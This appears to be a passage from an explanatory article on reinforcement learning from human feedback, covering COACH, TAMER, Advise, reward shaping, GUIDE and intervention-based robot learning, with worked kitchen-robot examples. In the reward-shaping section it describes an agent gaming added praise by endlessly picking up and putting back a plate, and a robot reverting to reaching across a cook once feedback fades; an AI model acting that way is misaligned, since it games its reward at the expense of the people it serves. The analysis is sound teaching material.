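| Walked through the green squares | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
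| Took the shortest permitted route | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen the agent do worse tended to praise a step that others criticized. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action is than what the agent would typically do under its current policy.

Suppose the kitchen robot can either fetch a plate by walking the long way round the counter, which is worth 6, or stand still, which is worth 2. At first it does each half the time, so its policy averages 4. The long way has an advantage of 6 − 4 = +2, and the person praises it. Later the robot discovers a short cut worth 8 and takes it half the time, and the long way the other half. Its policy now averages 7, so the long way has an advantage of 6 − 7 = −1, and the person criticises it. If the robot always took the long way, the advantage would be 0 and the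 person would give no feedback.

Feedback of this kind would match some habits of animal trainers, who praise an imperfect attempt as long as it is an improvement, stop praising behaviour that has become routine, and respond more strongly to bigger changes.

The dog experiment shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but its results fit the formula less well. A dog that took the detour in all three rounds was doing no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was about zero. Yet people criticised it at least as much as they criticised the dog that had got worse. They may have been comparing it with the ideal route, or with the progress they expected after two rounds of teaching. The formula also does not explain why Ho's participants still praised a dog after seven perfect days.

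### How COACH uses the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). Many reinforcement learning programs have an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates whether each one turned out better than expected. In COACH, the person is the critic. The program has no model of what the person will say next and simply uses each piece of feedback to make the action more or less likely:

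change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the step size, f is the feedback, and π(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s. The term ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that increases that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions having more chances to receive feedback.

Suppose the robot gives each action a score and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(score). The long way and standing still both have a score of 0, so each has a probability of 0.5. The robot takes the long way and the person presses "good", so f = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the score for the long way rises by 0.05 and the score for standing still falls by 0.05. The probability of taking the long way is now 0.525. If the person had pressed "bad", it would have dropped to 0.475.

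The argument that COACH converges relies on a known result about the expected return. The slope of the return, or how it changes as θ changes, is

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a)

where d(s) reflects how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted, and Q(s, a) is the action value. A robot that follows its policy samples these states and actions at the right rates. If the feedback equals Q(s, a) on average, the average COACH update therefore points up this slope.

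Subtracting the policy's average value V(s) from feedback equal to Q(s, a) gives the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). This doesn't change the average policy update. The probabilities of all the actions in a state always add up to 1, so any increase in some is balanced by a decrease in others, and the terms containing V(s) cancel. A person who gives the advantage as feedback therefore pushes the policy toward better performance on average. With suitable step sizes, the policy settles at a local optimum, where no small change would improve it.

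This guarantee depends on the person giving feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that the person cannot see the robot's policy and has to estimate it from the robot's actions. A "good" or "bad" also gives only the direction of the advantage, not its size, so the proof does not strictly cover a trainer limited to those two responses.

The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The program applied each button press to what the robot had been doing about 0.2 seconds earlier and, with decreasing strength, to the decisions before that. A special button for +4 applied to decisions much further back, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence. The robot learned each of five behaviours, including following a ball and moving back and forth between two objects, in less than two minutes.

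TAMER learned three of the five behaviors and often forgot what it had learned. In one test, the trainer used many quick presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then taught it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer rewarded it once, it moved forward. Suppose the reward model predicted 5 for staying and 3 for moving. A single press of +1 pulls the prediction for staying down towards 1, and once it falls below 3, the robot moves. TAMER in effect treated weaker praise as criticism, whereas in COACH any praise makes an action more likely. However, the only trainer was one of the researchers, who used techniques that COACH was designed to support.

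Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH to a deep neural network that learned behaviours in Minecraft from screen images. Their Deep COACH needed 10 to 15 minutes of human feedback. It stores short stretches of play that end in a press and learns from them repeatedly. As the policy changes, it reweights each stored action according to how likely the agent now is to choose it. The press itself stays the same, so a "good" that meant "better than usual" at the time may be out of date ten minutes later.

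Deep COACH also always takes the most probable action under its current policy, because a trainer can't easily judge a robot that keeps switching actions at random. According to the review *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), Deep COACH performed better than Deep TAMER and the original COACH on every behaviour tested, with much less feedback.

### What silence means

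COACH and TAMER learn nothing when the person says nothing. But when a dog trainer rewards every success with a treat and never scolds, withholding the treat also signals to the dog that it didn't succeed. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, built two programs that can use this information.

In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions but ignored mistakes. In 93, they usually responded to both. In six, they mostly punished mistakes and ignored correct actions, and in the other three they rarely responded at all.

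The model behind the programs assumes that the trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right, and with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. This gives

P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

Suppose the kitchen robot puts a plate by the pot, has no information about whether that was right, and gets no feedback. The table shows what the robot should conclude if the trainer makes a mistake 10% of the time.

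| Trainer's habit | μ₊ | μ₋ | P(silence) if right | P(silence) if wrong | Probability that the action was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards successes, ignores mistakes | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Punishes mistakes, ignores successes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Responds to nearly everything | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rarely responds | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

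SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) must be told in advance when the trainer tends to give or withhold feedback. I-SABL infers this from situations where it has already learned the right action. Suppose a robot has learned that soup belongs in a bowl. If the trainer says nothing when the robot puts it there, the trainer probably doesn't reward successes, so silence after other actions is more likely to mean they were correct. In online studies, both programs needed less feedback than programs that treated feedback as numbers.

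People's feedback habits also change with the task. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback* (2015), Peng, Loftin and colleagues had 30 online workers train a virtual dog to move between rooms and carry objects. The dog often behaved correctly without help, and in about four fifths of cases the trainers rarely responded to right or wrong actions. When they had a clear habit, it was usually to punish mistakes, the opposite of what Loftin and colleagues had found. Of the 30 workers, 26 changed their habits at least once. Some corrected the dog at first, then mostly watched once it had succeeded.

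A robot that learned early in the day that silence means "wrong" could therefore start abandoning good behavior in the afternoon, when silence means "carry on". The model treats a trainer's habits as fixed throughout a session, so it would have to keep re-estimating them to handle this change. Even a trainer who rarely responds may provide useful information. If a trainer comments on 5% of right actions and 40% of wrong ones, silence raises the probability that an action was right from 0.50 to 0.61.

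### Thumbs or numbers

SABL uses only whether feedback is positive, negative or absent. COACH can also use the size of the feedback, if people give larger numbers for larger improvements. Whether it is worthwhile to ask people for numbers depends on how carefully they choose them.

Ho's participants could set their slider anywhere, but 79% of their responses were very close to one of the five labelled points. The researchers gave later participants five buttons instead. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that the numbers people give as rewards are usually not optimal for learning.

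People may be more consistent when they have something to compare with. *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes a system that shows each new recording beside four the person has already scored and lets them revise the old scores. In a very small trial, about 300 scores were enough to teach a simulated robot to press a button. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people compared two recordings and showed on a slider how much better one was. The robot learned considerably more from the slider than from plain choices. People found plain choices slightly easier and, surprisingly, did not feel that the slider let them express more.

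Two buttons are probably even easier for someone busy with another job. Coroiu and colleagues note that such ratings take little effort, but that each carries less information, so the robot needs more of them. It could get more by asking.

### Asked or unasked

Coroiu and colleagues tested this in the virtual-reality experiment mentioned earlier, with 44 people recruited at their own institute in Germany. For up to 15 minutes, each person sorted objects into crates in a simulated workshop while a robot brought new crates and took the finished ones away. Two other robots moved around in the background. People used a feedback screen to rate whether the robot had kept a sufficient distance from others, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 people, the screen appeared after every third crate that the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 could open it whenever they liked.

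| | On request | At will |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 23 |
| Average number of ratings per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs-up for each extra unit of perceived safety | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

Asking produced many more ratings without a clear increase in mental effort or in the time people spent on each rating. But those ratings were almost unrelated to how safe people reported feeling in a questionnaire afterwards, whereas among people who gave feedback at will, those who felt safer were much more likely to give a thumbs-up. The last row of the table, calculated from the study's published estimates, shows this difference. Its size is very uncertain, and the data are compatible with anything from a small difference to a very large one.

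Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people who answered on request were judging the last few seconds, while the moments that had worried them came at other times. The questions also appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have made people more generous. The wording may have mattered too, because the robots always stopped before a collision, so the distance was arguably "sufficient" even when it felt too small.

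The researchers' estimates do not support their further conclusion that feedback at will was more sensitive to the robot's actual approaches. Close approaches made a thumbs-up slightly less likely among people who answered on request and had almost no effect among those who gave feedback at will. Neither the effect nor the difference between the groups is clearly distinguishable from zero.

Another four people completed the session without giving any feedback, and the researchers excluded them. These four were probably among the participants who could comment whenever they liked, since the others were repeatedly asked for feedback. If they kept quiet because they felt safe, the analysis left out the kind of silence that Loftin's programs are designed to interpret.

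The robot followed a fixed navigation program throughout and did not learn from these ratings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether five well-timed ratings would teach it more than nine requested ones. We also can't tell how people's feedback would change as the robot improved, though the dog experiments suggest that it would change.

### What remains of reward

Treating feedback as reward can still work. Sophie learned to bake a cake that way, and MacGlashan and colleagues mention successes with a prosthetic arm and an agent in an online chat room. The approach is safest when each decision is independent of the others, or when the agent ignores future feedback, as TAMER does. Ho and colleagues add that some of a comment's meaning probably comes from how pleasant or unpleasant it is. For example, it would be very hard to teach a dog that biscuits mean "wrong".

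For longer tasks, the evidence favours using feedback to find out what the person wants and treating that as the reward. Peng and colleagues describe a version of SABL that does this. It starts with a list of possible goals, each with its own reward function, and uses the person's feedback to estimate which goal is most likely. It then plans how to achieve that goal, even in places where it has never received feedback.

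Suppose the kitchen robot considers two goals equally likely: serving soup quickly and keeping the hatch clear. It puts a plate on the hatch, which is right for the first goal and wrong for the second, and the person presses "bad". If the person presses the wrong button 10% of the time, the probability that they want the hatch kept clear rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot can now plan for a clear hatch and gains nothing by collecting praise. But if the person pressed "bad" because the plate was dirty, the robot has become more confident in a goal the person did not have in mind.

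## How is human feedback combined with an explicit reward?

A robot often has both a reward function and a human teacher. In the kitchen, a written rule gives the robot 20 points for each soup while a cook watches and comments. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the two make up for each other's weaknesses. The soup points are correct by definition because they define the task, but they come rarely and late. The cook's comments arrive within seconds and can help the robot distinguish good moves from bad ones, but cooks make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

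### Adding praise to the score

The simplest method adds the two together:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w × H(s, a)

Here R is the environment reward, H is the person's feedback, and the weight w sets how many points a "good" is worth.

Suppose the robot is beside the plates with one soup to serve, and needs three steps to pick up a plate, fill it and deliver it. With a discount factor of 0.9, the 20 points are worth 0.9² × 20 = 16.2 at the start. If the cook says "good" whenever the robot picks up a plate, and the weight w is 5, serving the soup is worth 5 + 16.2 = 21.2. But the robot could also keep putting the plate back and picking it up again. That earns 5 points on every second step, which is worth 5 / (1 − 0.9²) = 26.3 if the robot never stops. The best policy is now to repeat this forever and never serve the soup. With a weight of 3, serving would still be worth more (19.2 versus 15.8),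 but the designer would have to know in advance which weights are safe.

Rewarding the agent for only the first plate would stop this loop. However, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus can change which route an agent prefers.

Adding reward to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved which additions are always safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and pays the robot for moving from s to the next state s′ according to

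F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

An agent that learns from R + F has the same best policies as one that learns from R alone, whatever potentials the designer picks. Any other fixed reward for moving between states changes the best policy in at least some tasks.

Suppose holding a plate has a potential of 5 and everything else has a potential of 0. Picking up a plate then earns 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5. Putting it back earns −5, or −4.5 after one step of discounting, so the robot gains nothing by repeating the two moves.

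| Robot's plan | Soup points only | With 5 points of praise per plate | With potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a plate, fill it, deliver it | 16.2 | 21.2 | 16.2 |
| Pick up a plate and put it back forever | 0 | 26.3 | 0 |

The same cancellation happens on any route. The robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, provided the potential is zero wherever the task can end. The robot still benefits, because it gets 4.5 points as soon as it picks up the plate instead of waiting for the soup points. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* explains that, in a simple learner that keeps a separate value for every state and action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting each value at Φ(s). Learning is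 therefore faster with good potentials and slower with bad ones.

Live feedback would rarely fit this pattern. Our cook would have to take back the praise every time the robot put a plate down, and give it −5 at the moment it delivered the soup. People usually comment on what the robot has done, whereas a potential describes how promising a situation is. It matters less if the cook's standards rise, because the proof also covers potentials that change during training. Each shaping reward must then use the potential of the old state as it was when the robot left it, and the potential of the new state as it was when the robot arrived. A learner that replays stored experience can break this rule if it updates only one of these potentials.

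Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary feedback into an added reward that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that a potential can depend on actions as well as states, but the agent must then add the potential back to its learned values when choosing actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential that changes over time, and later work showing that this conversion can alter the best policy. The researchers who found the problem proposed gradually shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training.

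### Eight ways to use the same trainer

Knox and Stone had already tried reducing the person's influence in their 2010 experiment. They picked a typical reward model and the best one from those of 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on Mountain Car. They then gave each model's predictions, Ĥ, to a conventional learning agent in eight different ways. The agent had 500 attempts to reach the hilltop and lost a point for every step it took.

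| Where the trainer's predictions enter | Method | Result compared with learning alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Add w × Ĥ to the environment reward and shrink w | Better |
| Inputs | Give Ĥ to the agent as an extra feature | Worse |
| Starting values | Train the action values to match a multiple of Ĥ before learning begins | Small, inconsistent gain |
| Action values | Add a fixed multiple of Ĥ wherever the agent uses its action values | Better |
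| Available actions | Add the option "do what TAMER would do" | Better with the best model, worse with the typical one |
| Choice of action | Add w × Ĥ to the action values only when choosing, and shrink w | Best overall |
| Control | Let TAMER choose with probability p, and shrink p | Better |
| Potential | Use the highest Ĥ in each state as its potential | Little effect |

Three of the four methods that worked reduced the trainer's influence by 2% after each attempt. About 13% was left after 100 attempts and almost nothing after 500, so the agent ended up learning almost entirely from the environment reward, and Ng, Harada and Russell's condition no longer mattered. The best method also used feedback only to influence which actions the car tried, while the agent's value estimates came from the environment reward alone. Most of the methods that led to better driving after 500 attempts still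 beat the unaided agent when it was given 1,000.

The potential-based method was safe but helped very little. It reduced all the predictions for a state to a single number, which lost the information about which action the trainer preferred. Knox and Stone concluded that human feedback may mostly indicate which actions are better in a situation and contain little information about how good the situation is. They added that the trainers might have adapted to TAMER, which ignores such information.

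Nearly all the methods also worked better when the agent started with low estimates of how well each action would turn out, even though the agent without human feedback learned best with high ones. When every estimate starts very high, trying an action can only lower its estimate. If feedback steers the agent towards good actions, their estimates therefore fall first, which makes the untried actions look better.

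The experiment covered only one task, and Knox and Stone used the best of several settings for each method that needed tuning. The trainers had also finished before the agent started, so none of them had to react to an agent learning from two sources at once.

### Treating feedback as evidence

All eight methods treat "good" as a quantity. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead treats it as a possibly mistaken report that the action was right. Its algorithm, Advise, needs an estimate of C, the probability that a piece of feedback is correct.

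Suppose C is 0.8 and the cook has twice approved of the robot fetching a plate in a particular situation. If fetching a plate is right, the probability of two approvals is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is wrong, both approvals must be mistakes, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. With no other information, the probability that the action is right is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.94. One "wrong" cancels one "right", so only the difference between their numbers, Δ, matters:

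P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

One net approval gives 0.80, and three give 0.98. If the cook is correct only 55% of the time, two net approvals give 0.60. If C is 0.5, the result is 0.5 however many net approvals there are, because the cook's feedback is no better than chance.

Advise also assumes that the person considers only one action right in each situation, so approval of one action counts against the others. It multiplies the resulting probabilities by the agent's own estimates of how likely each action is to be best. These estimates come from a version of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each action value is. The agent samples possible values many times and counts how often each action comes out best.

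Suppose the robot can fetch a plate or an onion, and its own experience favours the onion.

| Action | Robot's own estimate | From two approvals of the plate | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a plate | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.282 | 0.87 |
| Fetch an onion | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.041 | 0.13 |

At this point, the robot is still more likely to follow the cook's feedback and fetch a plate. If more experience raises the robot's own estimate for the onion to 0.99, the probability of fetching a plate falls to about 0.14. The designer doesn't have to set how fast the cook's influence fades, because that depends on how much evidence comes from the cook's feedback and how much from the robot's experience.

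Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher, which let them control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. They compared Advise with adding feedback to the reward and with two methods based on Knox and Stone's, which used feedback only to choose actions. The table shows how much more total reward each method earned over 300 games than learning without a teacher, as a share of the maximum possible reward.

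| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, imperfect feedback | Frogger, imperfect feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add to the reward | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Add to action values when choosing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Sometimes let the feedback choose | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Perfect feedback came after every action and was always correct. Imperfect feedback came after half of the actions and was correct 80% of the time. Advise did best in three of the four cases. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference. Their influence faded at a rate that suited the small game, so in the larger one it faded long before the agent had learned to play.

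The simulated teacher never responded late or praised an action merely for being an improvement, but real people do both. When a person praises a beginner for taking the long way round the counter, Advise treats the praise as evidence that the long way is best.

### Continuous scores and a stand-in for the trainer

Adding feedback to the reward can still work well with real people. In *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), 50 people trained agents in the three games from the CREW study. They gave a score at every step by hovering a mouse over a window instead of pressing buttons. The system added each score to the game's reward, assuming a fixed feedback delay of two seconds in Bowling and one second in the other games.

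After the trainer had given feedback for ten minutes, a learned model of the trainer scored the agent for another ten. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, the agents' success rates were up to 30% higher than those of agents trained with the same algorithm without human feedback, and they reached the same level in half the time. They also did much better than agents trained with an improved Deep TAMER, which doesn't use the game's reward. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well.

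The human-guided agents explored the treasure maze faster early in training, which probably explains much of their advantage, since the game gives no reward for searching. The game's reward may also have prevented the looping problem. The agent lost 1 point at every step, and the trainer's score could be at most 1, so praise could never outweigh the penalty for wandering.

The stand-in was harder to get right. *Pref-GUIDE* examined these recordings and found that people often gave very different scores to similar behaviour. It suggests that this is because trainers praise exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for the goal. A model that tries to predict the exact scores has to average the two standards.

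This is why *Pref-GUIDE* turns only scores given close together into preferences. Its five-second window holds ten scores, which gives 45 pairs. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the system records no preference. After the person left, agents trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the other two games. With feedback from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, Pref-GUIDE beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, because some people's scores were too erratic even over five seconds.

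A second version labels each pair of clips by the share of people's reward models that score one clip higher. If 35 of the 50 models favour a clip, the label for that pair is 0.7. Agents trained on these labels did best in all three games, whether or not the researchers selected the trainers. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, they also beat agents with an expert-designed reward for exploring and getting closer to the target. Pooling all the scores to train a single model worked less well in those two games because people score on different scales. However, using a separate model for each person takes far more human time, more than eight hours for one game with fifty people giving ten minutes each. Some agents, such as a kitchen robot working with one cook, may also have only one person to learn from.

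### Taking the controls

An intervention shows the robot what the person would do and suggests that what the robot was doing beforehand wasn't working. Recent studies of robot arms differ mainly in how they use these two kinds of information. The explicit reward in these studies is usually very simple. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), for example, the robot gets 10 points for completing the task and loses 0.05 on every other step.

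Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, first studied when people intervene. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They took over when the robot had stopped making progress. Its moves just before a takeover were hardly worse than its other moves, although many earlier models assume that people take over when the robot makes a bad move. The participants' corrections were worse than their own prepared demonstrations, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side.

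This makes it difficult to know what to penalise. *Res-HIL* (2026) subtracts λρⁱ from the reward of each step shortly before a takeover, where λ is the largest penalty, ρ controls how fast it fades, and i is 0 at the last step and rises by 1 for each earlier step. If λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5, the last step loses 0.1, the one before it 0.05, and the one before that 0.025. A cap keeps repeated takeovers from outweighing the reward for finishing the task. But if people wait until the robot has been stuck for some time, the step that caused the trouble may be too far back to receive a penalty.

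Q-OIL gives a bonus for the person's corrections instead, which can also reward the mistakes that led to them. Suppose the robot jams a plate into the rack, the cook takes over, and the correction earns a bonus of 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, an ordinary learner would add 0.45 to the value of jamming the plate. Teegavarapu and colleagues avoid this with two sets of value estimates. The first uses only the task reward. The second adds the bonus to the corrections themselves, but takes the value of everything that happens later from the first. The bonus therefore makes the correction more attractive without doing the same for the mistake. It has less effect as the robot improves and the person intervenes less.

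On two tasks for a two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded more often than a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of attempts, compared with 0% for the other method, and poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70%, compared with 30%. The coffee results come from only ten attempts per method. Q-OIL also needed fewer interventions.

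*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses human actions to mark out a region of reasonable behaviour. The system steers the robot back towards what people did when it leaves this region, but otherwise lets it choose whatever action it estimates will work best. The researchers compared this with three other methods. HG-DAgger copies human corrections, SiLRI adjusts how closely it copies them in each situation, and HIL-SERL stores them alongside the robot's own experience and learns from the task reward.

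| Task | ReF-HIL | HG-DAgger | SiLRI | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block into place | 100% | 86.7% | 55% | 16.7% |
| Unscrew a bottle cap | 100% | 76.7% | 36.7% | 1.7% |
| Fit a gear | 95% | 38.3% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Insert a plug | 91.7% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Route two cables | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training, depending on the task. HIL-SERL has achieved high success rates elsewhere, so its poor results here are probably due to the short training time.

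In a further test on the cable task, Luo and colleagues added a penalty for departing from human-like actions, even inside the permitted region. Both versions improved at first, but after about 70 minutes the robot with the penalty succeeded 45% of the time and the one without it 90%. This suggests that copying holds a robot back by keeping it close to human-like actions, though each version had only one training run. The region itself can also be too restrictive, as removing it raised success on the gear task from 95% to 100%.

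These methods need little of the person's time. In *Hierarchical Residual Policy Learning for Real-World Mobile Manipulation with Sparse Human Guidance* (2026), people controlled 15 to 20% of the steps early in training and 0 to 3% near the end. In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot learned to fit windows with 2 mm of clearance on each side. It succeeded every time after three hours of training, including 12 to 15 minutes of human control. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses another AI agent to do some of the intervening. It cut human interventions by 57% compared with HIL-SERL while raising average success by 8.6%.

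But a person has to keep watching the agent to take over at the right moment. Someone who controls it for only fifteen minutes may still have to watch it for three hours, which a cook who is also making their own soups can't do.

### Wrong, missing and conflicting feedback

Occasional mistakes do the most damage when the system gives feedback a large fixed value. In one of Griffith and colleagues' Pac-Man tests, treating each label as worth 1,000 points when choosing actions helped the agent when 80% of the labels were correct. When only 55% were correct, the same setting made the agent learn far more slowly than one with no teacher. Advise can adjust for unreliable feedback, but it needs a reasonable estimate of C, the probability that a label is correct. When C was 0.8, estimating it as 0.55 wasted nearly all the feedback. Estimating it as 1 sped up learning in these games, but Griffith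 and colleagues warn that overconfidence can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare.

No setting of C protects Advise from a cook who keeps making the same mistake, because the formula assumes that errors are independent. At C = 0.8, five approvals of the wrong plate give a probability of 0.999 that it is the right one. Only the robot's own experience can correct the error. Similarly, a robot can improve on a clumsy correction if it also learns from the task reward, but not if it only copies the correction.

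When the trainer leaves, a robot that has been learning from the sum of praise and points suddenly gets less reward for the same behaviour. GUIDE's stand-in for the trainer avoids this drop but may repeat the trainer's mistakes indefinitely. Advise needs no stand-in because it keeps a count of past approvals, but it gives early approvals as much weight as recent ones. In Knox and Stone's best method, the trainer's absence hardly matters because the influence of the feedback fades over time anyway.

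Fading out human feedback works well for settling disagreements when the reward function is right and the person is sometimes wrong, but it fails when the person objects to something the reward function leaves out. *OHP-RL* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to press a bell. People want it to approach from above and press safely, but a reward for ringing the bell is just as high if the robot takes a rough shortcut. The method therefore treats human interventions as preferences about how the robot should behave, as well as examples of what to do.

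In the kitchen, a cook might push the robot's arm away whenever it reaches across them. If reaching across saves time and the cook's influence fades, the robot will learn to keep its distance but later go back to reaching across, because that earns more soup points. Advice about how to carry a plate can safely fade once the robot has found out what works, but the objection to reaching across has to stay in the reward for as long as the cook and the robot share the kitchen.

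## How do instructions in words become something an agent can learn from?

A cook who pushes a robot's arm away shows that something is wrong, but the robot has to work out what. The cook can be more specific with words, by giving an instruction ("fetch the onions"), a description ("we have no onions") or an evaluation ("that was slow").

| What the cook says | About this moment | About later moments |
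|---|---|---|
| "Fetch the onions" | Which action to take | Little, unless the robot works out why the cook wanted them |
| "Onions are what we lack" | Any action that brings onions is useful | The same, until somebody restocks the shelf |
| "That was slow" | The last action fell short, but not what to do instead | Doing it the same way will probably displease the cook again |

A description of the cook's preferences, such as "I don't like you reaching across me", gives the robot direct information about the reward function and may hold for years, while a description of the kitchen can go out of date within minutes.

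### From a sentence to a reward function

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, fitted all three kinds of remark into one calculation. They assumed that every feature of a situation has a weight, which is how much the person likes it, and that the reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. Their program extracts two things from a sentence: its sentiment ζ, a number for how positive it is, and the features f that it is about. It then estimates the weights w that best fit

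ζ = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + noise

The kind of sentence a person uses determines which features the feedback applies to. "Good job" applies to everything the agent has just done. "You should have gone to the living room" applies to the features of the action the agent should have taken instead. "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names the feature directly.

Suppose the robot carries a plate and walks behind the cook to avoid a collision. The cook says "good job", which the program scores at 15 and attributes equally to two features, carrying plates and walking behind the cook. With the study's settings, each feature's weight rises from 0 to about 14.4, and its variance falls from 25 to about 13. The weights are still quite uncertain because the cook might love one feature and not care about the other. If the cook says "I like it when you walk behind me" instead, the weight for walking behind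 rises to 14.7 and its variance falls to 0.5. The weight for carrying plates doesn't change.

In a study of which kinds of remark people use, 104 pairs played a game in which a learner steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. A teacher, who could see what each shape was worth, sent chat messages after every round. Evaluations appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions in 34%, and instructions about what the learner should have done in only 6%. Teachers mostly described at first and switched to evaluation as the learner improved. Instructions were probably rare because it is easier to name a good colour than to list the best set of objects to collect.

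Another 148 people then each taught one of three programs. The best program averaged 42.8% of the highest possible score, close to the 44.3% for human learners, who could also see their own scores. It treated a bare mention such as "pink circles" as praise and assumed that features the teacher didn't mention didn't matter. A version without these two assumptions averaged 34.7%. In a separate test on recorded messages, the best program scored 58.2% when it learned only from descriptions, 50.4% from evaluations and 31.7% from instructions. But it recognised features using hand-written lists of words for a few colours and shapes, and a cook's vocabulary is much larger.

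### When to instruct and when to describe

The better kind of remark also depends on how long the agent will have to manage alone. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled a guide who helps a tourist choose mushrooms. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, while spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1. The tourist knows none of this. The guide can see only the first patch of mushrooms and makes one remark. If the tourist visits H patches and picks one mushroom in each, the remark is worth an average of

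U = (1/H) × U_now + (1 − 1/H) × U_later

per patch, where U_now is the expected reward in the first patch and U_later is the expected reward in a later one.

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a plain red one worth 0 and a spotted blue one worth −1. Each later patch contains three of the nine possible kinds. The table is based on a tourist who takes whichever mushroom seems best and guesses when several seem equally good.

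| Guide's remark | First patch | Average later patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1 | 0.25 | **1** | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.5 | **0.73** | 0.85 |
| "Green is worth 2" | 0 | 1.29 | 0 | 0.64 | **0.96** |

The instruction is best for one patch, but two thirds of later patches have no spotted red mushroom. The remark about green is useless in the first patch, where nothing is green, but it is the best of the three over four patches.

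In an online experiment, 99 people each advised 28 tourists, choosing their remarks from menus. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four, much as the model predicts.

An agent can also learn about preferences from an instruction by considering why the person gave it. "Take the spotted red one" suggests that this mushroom is better than the two beside it, which is evidence about spots and colours. How widely that evidence applies depends on whether the guide was thinking only of this patch. The agent can estimate this because guides who are thinking further ahead tend to describe mushrooms rather than say which one to take. An agent that reasoned this way about people's remarks earned an average of 0.94 in future patches, while one that took them literally earned 0.79.

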